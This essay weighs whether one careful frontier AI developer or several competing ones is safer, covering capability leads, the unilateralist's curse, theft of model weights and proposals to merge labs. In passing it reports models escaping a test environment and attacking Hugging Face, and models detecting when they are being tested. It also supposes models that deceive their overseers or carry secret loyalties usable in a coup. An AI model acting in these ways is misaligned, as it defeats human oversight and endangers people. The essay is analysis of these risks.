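# One careful AI developer or many competing ones: which is safer, and what caution costs

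## The question and the companies it concerns

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the autumn of 2026, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, held back training on safety grounds (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), while a third, Google, released a stronger model. People who worry about catastrophes from AI disagree about situations like this. Some would prefer one cautious company well ahead of everyone else. Some think several competitors are safer than any single leader, however well it means, and others want a binding limit on how fast the whole field advances. Slowing down also reduces a company's product quality, revenue and influence, and its rivals may not suffer the same losses.

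A race is a contest in which being first is valuable enough that each developer gains by moving faster than it would without rivals. A lead is the time a rival would need to match the most advanced developer's current models. A developer with a long lead can use some of that time for safety work and still be first, but a developer with a short lead can't, or at least tends to believe it can't.

### How many developers, and how careful

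Anthropic's well-known argument for its own existence is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Lawfare quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet." Anthropic's arrival added another developer at the frontier, but its argument addresses only which developers should be there, not how many.

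The usual comparison sets one safety-minded lab against several careless ones, which changes two things at once. With number and caution apart, there are four cases:

- One careful developer has time to test and nobody pushing it, though everything then depends on its judgement staying good.
- One careless developer has the same freedom and wastes it. Having no rivals doesn't make a company diligent, and there is no competitor around to show that better work is possible.
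- Several careful developers each hold back what fails their tests, and each has to trust that the others are doing likewise. A common rule, meaning a limit on pace that binds every frontier developer at once, aims at something like this.
- Several careless developers are the race as its critics usually picture it.

The usual comparison leaves out a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that over some period a careful developer has a 2% chance of losing control of its systems, a careless one has a 10% chance, and the failures are independent. If *n* developers each run a risk *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

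| | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (2% each) | 2% | about 10% |
| Careless (10% each) | 10% | about 41% |

Five careless developers pose about twenty times the risk of one careful developer. On these numbers, one careless developer is roughly as dangerous as five careful ones, so the twentyfold gap is not evidence that either the number of developers or their caution matters more.

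The arithmetic is crude. Labs train similar models by similar methods, so their failures are probably correlated, which would bring the figures in the right-hand column down towards those in the left. The arithmetic also treats caution as fixed, but much of the disagreement is over whether competition changes it. Competition might make labs less cautious. Anthropic claims to produce the opposite effect, a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi explains this as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces spread them to other companies.

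"Careful" can also mean either more careful than the competition or careful enough to avoid a catastrophe. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and if that is right, the cautious lab in the usual comparison is cautious only relative to its rivals. Outsiders have trouble judging whether a lab is careful in either sense. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks, or plans for managing risk, in 2025, but most such commitments remain voluntary.

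### Who the developers are and how far apart they run

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names the four biggest labs as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk heads. Meta could reasonably be counted as a fifth. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, September 2026) argued instead that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress and that the rest would struggle to catch them, but Google's release later that autumn makes that view harder to defend. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them.

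The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The table below lists some of the leading models in Epoch AI's data for spring 2026. The last column converts points into months at 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the frontier since September 2024.

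| Developer | Model, with 2026 release month | Score | Rough distance from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | 156.6 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, April | 156.2 | 3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, April | 151.6 | 7 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, April | 150.2 | 8 months |
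| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1, April | 149.9 | 8 months |

Anthropic, Google and Z.ai have all released newer models since, so the order is out of date. It was already uncertain, because Epoch's ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) and Muse Spark (151 to 164) overlap. The size of the gaps is more useful, and it agrees with what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei had some reason to describe the gaps as small, since he was arguing that a six-week delay is a serious sacrifice, but Epoch has no such reason and its figures are much the same.

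Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they understate the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

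The same article reports an estimate by the think tank IFP based on computing power. The top US labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past experience should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, though there is little evidence for that figure. If it is even roughly right, the size of the lead depends partly on how much access the leading labs give others to their models.

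Open-weight models have been closer to the frontier. Since January 2026 they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The mismatch is presumably because the frontier rose in jumps over that period, and it means the months in the table are only approximate.) The true lag may be longer, because Epoch AI cautions that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks and mentions some evidence of this among open-weight models.

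Models rarely lead the index for long. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Since February 2024 a new model has taken the lead 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The leading company changes less often, because a company's new model can overtake its own previous one. OpenAI made four of the first five models on Epoch AI's list of record-holders among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

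No AI developer currently has a comfortable lead. That would change only if the field consolidated into fewer frontier developers, or if one developer pulled ahead by a margin no one has achieved since GPT-4.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Arguments about whether one developer or many would be safer mostly concern a narrower set of outcomes: loss of control, misuse by outsiders and concentration of power.

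Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack hurt nobody, but Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before deployment may not catch the problem. Having more developers creates more places where control can fail and, if they are racing, each has less time to check its work.

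Misuse by outsiders covers criminals, terrorists or hostile states using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. The risk depends on the weakest safeguard on any model capable enough to do harm, so one lab's refusals achieve little if the user can go to another lab. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, which takes a few months on Epoch's figures, anyone can run it on their own machines, out of sight of its developer. A careful leader can give defenders some time, and how much depends on the length of its lead.

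Power concentration means that one company, government or small group gains control that others can no longer check. Quartz describes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei repeatedly refers to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates and able to coordinate flawlessly. If a single company owned the only such datacenter, careful testing would not limit what the company could do with it afterwards, and a company can be scrupulous about accidents and still seek power. Having more developers probably reduces this particular risk, because each one near the frontier limits what the others can get away with.

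A single careful lab can look best to someone worried about accidents but alarming to someone worried about who ends up in charge. Much of the argument over one lab or many is about which of these outcomes to fear more, and people don't always say which one they have in mind.

### Where a developer can slow down

"Slowing down" can mean a delay at any of three points. The first is pretraining, in which a large language model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. It is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's autumn delay is at this stage. Postponing pretraining pushes back everything that depends on the new model, but other research can continue. Anthropic has carried on with smaller-scale work, which will offset part of the lost time.

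The next stage is internal deployment, when a company's own staff can use a finished model before any customer does, including for AI research. A delay at this stage matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI assistance, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has responded with a trial rule that keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days. Lotz reports that Amodei calls the rule a small first step toward a speed limit.

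Amodei has said that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from release from February to June 2026 and likely gave up a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Holding a model back keeps it away from outsiders who would misuse it, unless they steal it. It does much less to prevent loss of control inside the company. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in a test environment, not with a customer. ChinaTalk does not call a release delay "pacing", because capabilities keep growing at the same rate inside the company. A company that withholds a model from the public but keeps using it in-house may even add to the concentration of power, because it has abilities that nobody else can buy.

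Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but pretraining and internal use are much harder to observe. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the run it postponed. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A private company making the same claim would have no prospectus to support it.

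## The case for one careful developer in the lead

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its newest model needs time to repair it, and it can take more time if its rivals are far behind. Supporters of a single careful leader also argue that fewer frontier developers would mean fewer chances for someone to make a fatal mistake and fewer places from which a thief could steal a dangerous model.

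These arguments support two somewhat different arrangements. The argument about time favours a long lead, even if many companies are following. The arguments about mistakes and theft favour having few developers, whether or not one is far ahead. People who want a careful leader often use both kinds of argument, but a reason for one arrangement isn't automatically a reason for the other.

### Spending a lead

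Suppose two developers each discover that their newest model deceives its overseers, and each expects the repair to take four months. One is a year ahead of its nearest rival, so it can stop for four months and still be eight months ahead. The other is six weeks ahead, so if it stops, a rival will pass it about eleven weeks before the repair is finished. The most capable model in the world will then be one that may have the same fault, and its developer may not have looked for it.

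Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies this reasoning to countries. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) The further ahead the United States is of China, the less reason it has to hurry, so speeding up now can make it possible to go slowly later. According to Forethought, a leader should save its lead so it can go slowly between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability, because that is when AI first threatens humanity's survival and when safety work is particularly valuable.

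Supporters also expect a leader to use the time for more than repairing its own model. Once AI systems are about as capable as human researchers, a developer could set very many copies of them to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It could also use them to find and fix security holes in other people's software, or to produce demonstrations of danger that would persuade less cautious companies to stop.

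The argument depends on this extra work, because the followers keep advancing while the leader pauses, and they reach the same dangerous level of capability when the lead runs out. If the leader has made only its own model safe, the danger from the followers' models remains. By then it needs to have produced a safety method that the followers will adopt, defences that hold up against their systems, or enough evidence to get somebody to stop them.

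A lead is also hard to keep for later use. Rivals can shorten it by distillation or theft, and it shrinks in calendar time if everyone's research speeds up. The recent pace on Epoch AI's index is 14 points a year, so a follower needs six months to make up 7 points. If AI assistance doubles that pace, the follower needs three months. The leader may also speed up and widen the gap in points, but then it is using its advantage to go faster, and it still has to stop at some point for the lead to be useful.

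A developer in the lead might not stop. Forethought points out that if the United States merged its projects to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a larger lead. The merger also might not increase the lead. Pooling computing power would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own projects.

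No developer currently has a year's lead, so a cautious company that wanted to use one would first have to pull ahead of the others or persuade them to slow down.

### More developers, more chances of a fatal mistake

The argument from numbers uses the formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose every developer is equally careful and has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake. How much the number of developers matters then depends on whether they would fail for separate reasons or for the same one.

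| Developers | Separate causes | About half the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Three | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Six | 26% | 16% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, a flaw in a method that all the developers use ruins either all of them or none, so extra developers add nothing to the risk. In the middle column, each developer has some chance of hitting a shared flaw and about the same chance of making a mistake of its own. Something like the middle column is probably closest to reality, though nobody knows how much of the risk is shared. The labs share many methods, but they run separate computer systems and decide separately when a model is ready, so a badly sealed test environment at one company doesn't necessarily mean there is one at another.

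If each developer's risk has separate causes, six developers would each have to reduce their risk to about 0.9% to be as safe together as one developer at 5%, which would be difficult. However, a merger that left careless managers in charge could eliminate the whole benefit of having one developer.

With more developers, more people can also decide to go ahead with something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member can act without the others' agreement. The action has a true value, which is negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows that value, so each member estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When the action is harmful, members with sensible estimates hold back, but the member with the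 most overoptimistic estimate can still go ahead, in effect deciding for the whole group.

One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of acting is −1, and the errors in people's estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. If four people are each free to act, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is about 58%. The formula is the same as for accidents, but *p* is now the chance of misjudging a decision.

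Frontier labs face decisions of this kind. If four of five labs declined to publish the weights (the trained parameters) of a model that helps people make biological weapons, their caution would achieve very little once the fifth published them. The labs' real situation is probably worse than the one in the theoretical model, which assumes that nobody gains personally by acting. A company that expects profit or influence from being first has a motive to believe the optimistic estimate.

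Having a single developer would remove the unilateralist's curse, but it isn't the best remedy. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest member decides for everyone. The rule works fairly well because it stops the most optimistic member from always getting their way, but it gives no protection if the tallest member has poor judgement. They find that a majority vote does better. With their numbers, five members who vote would go ahead wrongly only about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for one member deciding alone. This favours several developers making the most dangerous decisions jointly over one developer making them alone, provided that the five make independent errors and the losers accept the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines,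 which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

One objection to using the unilateralist's curse in this way is that it doesn't affect all agents. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who know they are fallible can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle. In one version of their model, a member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if they estimate it at above 1. So a lab with several capable rivals should want stronger evidence before a risky step than a lab working alone. But competition normally pushes companies to act on weaker evidence, so it is hard to put much faith in this remedy.

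The other objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes a concession in the original paper that a rule against acting alone might not have improved history. Dissidents and whistleblowers often did good by ignoring their peers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that more rashness helped them. Neither reply is easy to check. The objection is weaker when a mistake is permanent, because a society has to survive a harmful experiment to learn from it.

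### Protecting the models from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights has most of what they need to run it, without the safeguards its developer built around it. A careful developer could therefore end up supplying a careless one if its weights were stolen. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the areas where it needs to improve quickly and dramatically.

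A single project would have some clear security advantages. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any of the separate companies, and it could use the US government's best protection if it worked closely with the government. Better security would make a lead over China more dependable, since China could shorten a year's lead by stealing the model.

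Forethought doubts that one very large project would necessarily have fewer weak points to attack. Some weak points increase with the number of projects, but others increase with the number of people and buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project with 5,000 staff replaces three companies with 1,000 each. One security system replaces three, but a spy has two-thirds more people to bribe or trick. The project would also be a more tempting target than any of the companies, so serious attacks might begin sooner, before its defences were ready.

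Forethought concludes that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and it does not settle which effect would be larger. Merging the companies' projects would probably do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to persist. A government could also require strong security at several companies without merging them.

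None of this helps much if one careful company leads and the others stay in business. A thief who can't break into the leader's systems can try the second-best developer, whose model is currently only a few months behind.

### Who has wanted a single leader

OpenAI made the clearest commitment to this idea in its 2018 charter. The company worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

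If every developer had made and kept this promise, the race would have ended in one well-staffed project with nobody close behind. But the promise let OpenAI judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and whether its chances had passed 50%, and a company in a close race has reasons to answer no to both. It also applied only if the rival would finish first, so a company confident of winning never had to consider it. The charter doesn't cover the present case, in which several strong developers are a few months apart and each claims to take safety seriously.

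In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause on stepping aside, along with its cap on investors' returns, as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that the company's newer statement of principles no longer mentions stepping aside. In that statement, *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Solving problems together before anyone proceeds is closer to following a common rule than to relying on a single leader. Altman also writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, and that he would much rather see power spread among people than held by a few companies.

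Anthropic argues in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that safety research has to happen at the frontier, because many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer more easily. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

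This argument supports being near the front, but not necessarily in the lead. Anthropic said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It acknowledged that safety research at the frontier might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models that no longer matter.

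The strength of the argument depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. Anthropic considers three possibilities. If existing methods are already almost enough, catastrophe is unlikely whichever developer leads. If safety is difficult but achievable, a careful lab with access to the best models could make a real difference, so the case for Anthropic is strongest here. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and a careful lab's job is to find that out and raise the alarm. The company warns that the signs of this last case could be sudden and hard to spot. A lab that plans to race until it sees those signs may therefore see them too late.

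Holden Karnofsky has defended a similar idea, which he calls a successful, careful AI lab. He cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's president. Such a lab can be useful without being far ahead, because it can fund safety research from its revenue and other companies can copy practices it has shown to work. With a lead of several months, it could do the large-scale automated safety research described above. Karnofsky has also acknowledged that the strategy could do great harm, because outsiders can't reliably tell whether a lab's leaders deserve their trust, and the leaders can nearly always find a reason to move fast now in order to do good later.

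Other proposals would put governments in charge of a single project. Some are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and one is for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how such a project should be designed if the first developer of AGI might become so powerful that it was, in effect, a world government. In that case, it favours a coalition of democratic governments over a company or a single government, because each member could resist another that turned authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, like the early agreements behind the satellite organisation Intelsat, and the members would have fixed, weighted votes. Forethought says these are reasons to prefer one kind of project if that scenario is likely, and that other considerations could outweigh them.

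A government project could avoid commercial pressure, but it wouldn't necessarily end the race. Countries left outside might fear that the members were about to rule them. Forethought suggests that they might then steal the weights, cut corners on safety in their own project, or even attack the facilities, so it wants the members to offer outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. In the earlier note on merging Western projects, Forethought tentatively opposes a merger because of the danger of concentrated power, but it also describes a more limited project, in which a central body would only pretrain and safety-test models. That body would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

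### Joining the race in order to lead it

To lead, a careful company has to train more capable models, hire researchers and raise money as fast as its rivals do, which makes it another competitor in a race it considers dangerous. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, writing that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's founding team included people who had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so its creation split one experienced group between two competing developers.

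The usual reply, which Anthropic makes on its own behalf, is that powerful AI is coming regardless. Whether this reply is convincing depends on how the newcomer affects everyone else. The table below again uses invented numbers. Five existing developers each have a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the newcomer has a 2% chance, and the failures are independent.

| What the careful newcomer does | Chance that at least one developer fails |
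|---|---|
| Stays out | 23% |
| Joins and has no effect on the others | 24% |
| Joins, and the others improve to 4% each | 20% |
| Joins, and the others worsen to 6% each | 28% |
| Takes the place of one of the five | 20% |

The newcomer's effect on the other five matters far more than its own 2% risk, and even a small effect can decide whether the newcomer makes the world safer. It does if the others copy enough of its practices to cut their risk from 5% to below about 4.6% each. But if its presence makes them hurry and raises their risk by a similar amount, the world is more dangerous, however careful the newcomer is. Driving out a careless rival by taking its customers, staff and money reduces risk as much as a substantial improvement by everybody, but a company that attracts new investment into the field may not displace anyone.

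The reply holds only if the other developers would reach dangerous capabilities at nearly the same time whether or not the careful company took part. This is easiest to believe of a company that stays slightly behind and releases nothing better than what is already available, as Anthropic did with the first Claude. It is much harder to believe of a company that is a year ahead, because that company is itself bringing dangerous capabilities closer. A careful company can't easily claim that it barely affects the pace while also trying to build a lead long enough to use for safety work. Keeping its best models in-house would reduce the pressure on rivals somewhat, at least until they found out, but the company would lose revenue it needs to stay ahead.

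The careful company would also have to recognise when to stop, and then actually stop, after years of telling itself that it had to keep up. If companies can't do that, the reply is very weak.

Lastly, the reply assumes that the others would carry on regardless. Every frontier lab can say this, and each could be right that the others would continue if it stopped alone, even if all of them would gladly stop together. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rejected the common picture of developers who all wish to slow down but feel forced to race, because he thinks too many of them want to race. If he is right, a careful company that stayed out would achieve little. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 suggest that at least some leading developers are willing to slow down, although Google's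 release during the same months fits his view better. The case for trying to outrun other developers gets weaker as the number who would stop if the others did increases.

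## The case for several competing developers

A careful company that pulled far ahead would have time for safety work, but nobody else could stop it from misusing what it had built. People who prefer several competing developers often fear such misuse more than an accident. They also expect rivals to find one another's mistakes, and many doubt that anyone can tell in advance which developer deserves to lead.

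### What a sole developer could do with its power

Markets, courts and rival firms all limit what a technology company can do. Customers who dislike its prices or conduct can buy from a competitor, and regulators can take it to court with help from engineers at other firms who understand the technology. If only one company could build the most capable AI, customers would have no equivalent product to switch to, and most of the people qualified to testify against the company would work for it. Its systems might also be better than anyone else's at legal argument, lobbying and breaking into computers, which could let it outmatch the institutions meant to restrain it.

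A sole developer would also have less reason to share its best systems. Forethought points out that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A company without competitors could keep its best systems for itself while everyone else fell further behind. The company and the US government would probably also become less independent of each other, because a president with limited attention could give more of it to one project than to each of five.

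The most extreme danger is a coup. Seizing a country has normally required many soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do these people's work without refusing. A head of state who openly controls the armed forces' AI could order a coup. So could somebody inside the developer who has given the models a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but act for that person when it matters. Or a small group might use capabilities nobody else has to plan the coup and to hack or persuade anyone in its way.

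Rival developers would help against secret loyalties, because they have the expertise to examine a suspicious model. They would also make it harder for a small group to have capabilities nobody else can match. They would help much less against a head of state, because an army that bought its AI from five suppliers would be no safer if all five sold systems that obey any order from the top. Rules about which orders military AI will follow therefore matter however many developers there are.

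A human coup could also lead to loss of control over AI. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with a great deal of power, and they couldn't easily have other people monitor those systems. If the systems had hidden aims, they would have an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

Some critics compare a single AGI project to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts people who try to use it for good. The comparison can hold even if nothing about the technology is evil, because people and organisations behave decently partly out of need for other people's cooperation. A project that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would lose that reason to behave well. It would also attract people who want power, who would try to take it over.

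The critics would still object if the project stayed benevolent. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not living at somebody else's mercy. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can change his mind. On this view, a project that gains enough power to rule the world has wronged everyone else whatever it does next, while a company that gains influence by selling people things they want has not. Three projects with that much power would be better than one, although their owners might collude.

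This is a good reason to fear a single project, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are better. Someone who thinks five racing labs would probably lose control of their systems could agree with all of it and still reluctantly choose the single project.

### Forethought's case against a merger

Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tried to weigh these dangers against the benefits of merging the West's AGI projects. In this debate, a merger means that only one organisation pretrains frontier models, so several strictly regulated companies still count as separate projects. Critics reply that rules strict enough to control who may train which models, and when, amount to a merger. The distinction is still useful because a regulator can have the power to forbid a model without owning one itself.

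A merger would end racing between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson consider this a fairly small benefit. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Companies also compete to look responsible, which sometimes makes them safer.

They think China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up its own AI development, and might even try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. So they don't expect a merger to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much or make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first.

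Hadshar and Davidson weighed these doubtful benefits against the concentration of power, which a merger would clearly increase. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and its charter could forbid it to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. But a sole project would follow its charter only as long as somebody could force it to, whereas a company with competitors has to offer good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that looked nearly robust enough to hold once the project had huge amounts of power.

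Hadshar and Davidson therefore guess that merging is "probably net bad", though they call this very uncertain. The answer depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field do, and they had not modelled the trade-off between risks. If a merger cut the risk of takeover by a fifth, someone who put that risk at 50% would expect it to fall by ten percentage points. Someone who put it at 10% would expect it to fall by only two, which a higher risk of dictatorship could easily outweigh. They also say they could be wrong if only a merged project could protect its models from thieves, if regulation of separate companies would fail, or if China would lack the computing power to respond.

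They think the quality of the projects matters more than the number. One project could be an unaccountable monopoly or could have real checks on it. Several projects could face rules that prevent disasters or rules that just waste safety researchers' time. The good versions of both depend on a competent US government, and a government that would run one project badly would probably regulate several badly too. Companies also make different decisions about hiring, testing and research, and a merged project is unlikely to be as well run as the best of them.

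Some people favour designing a merged project now because they think a merger is inevitable. One reason they give is the rising cost of training. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to few projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI costs $100 billion to develop and brings in $250 billion, two companies can split the revenue and each make a profit, though three can't. (In practice competition would lower prices, so the revenue would have to be higher than this.)

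Another reason to support competition is that one company might pull permanently ahead once AI systems did most of its research. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Another rule could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best. Either rule would make it harder for the leader to dominate, but would also shorten the lead that a careful company might use for safety work.

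### How rivals correct one another

A company has an incentive to believe that its own model is safe, partly because of the money it has already spent. Its competitors have an incentive to look for faults, and they have the staff and computers to find them, which most academics and journalists don't. Forethought expects competitors to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research so as to look more responsible. A sole developer could hire outside testers, but it would choose and pay them itself.

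Several developers can also try different safety methods. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each developer has a 40% chance of finding a reliable way to control its most advanced systems, and that the developers succeed or fail independently.

| Developers | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% |
| Three | 78% | 6% |
| Five | 92% | 1% |

Five developers are much better than one if a single success can rescue everybody, but much worse if a single failure can ruin everybody. A successful lab could rescue the others by sharing its method, proving that the usual methods produce dangerous systems, or selling a safe product that left its rivals no excuse for selling unsafe ones. But a working method would be a valuable trade secret, so the lab might not share it, and evidence of danger might not persuade a company that is about to overtake the leader.

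How capable the systems are probably determines which column matters more. As long as a failure at one lab does limited damage, the others can learn from it, so variety is useful. Once a single uncontrolled system could design a weapon that kills most people, another lab's success may come too late to help.

Staff are another check. An engineer who thinks an employer is reckless can resign more easily if a competitor will hire them, and the threat of losing many people at once can change a company's decisions. This happened at OpenAI after its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, complained that five unaccountable people had made the decision on secret information and refused to explain it until employees threatened to quit in large numbers (Fortune, 2023). Altman soon returned. The episode shows that staff can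 overrule a board, but the board was supposed to be the check on OpenAI's management. Staff who can leave may therefore protect the public from a reckless company, but they may also shield a popular chief executive from oversight.

Competition also gives customers and governments a choice of suppliers. A government with several suppliers can compare their claims and drop one that won't allow inspections. Customers have some selfish interest in safety, because a system that deceives its owner is a bad product, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Very few customers could check a technical argument that a model is safe, so they would have to rely on a regulator or a testing institute.

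All these checks get weaker if the developers share faults, for example because one contractor builds tests for several of them and makes the same mistake each time. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes a related problem in groups of similar AI agents. When the agents share a flaw, they all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, and the people monitoring them see what looks like agreement. Likewise, if five labs all passed one another's models using similar tests, the result would be less reassuring than it looked.

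### Frequent releases

OpenAI has long argued that society is safer if people encounter powerful AI gradually. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would give people and institutions time to understand them, adapt the economy and pass regulations. It hoped this would leave fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Under that assumption, the safest policy was to treat each early system with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant, which is why OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It says that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because the way to make the next system safe is to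 learn from how people use and misuse the current one.

A sole developer could also release models frequently, but nothing would force it to. A company with close rivals loses customers if it holds back a good model for a year. Competition therefore tends to produce frequent releases, which also improve safety somewhat if OpenAI is right.

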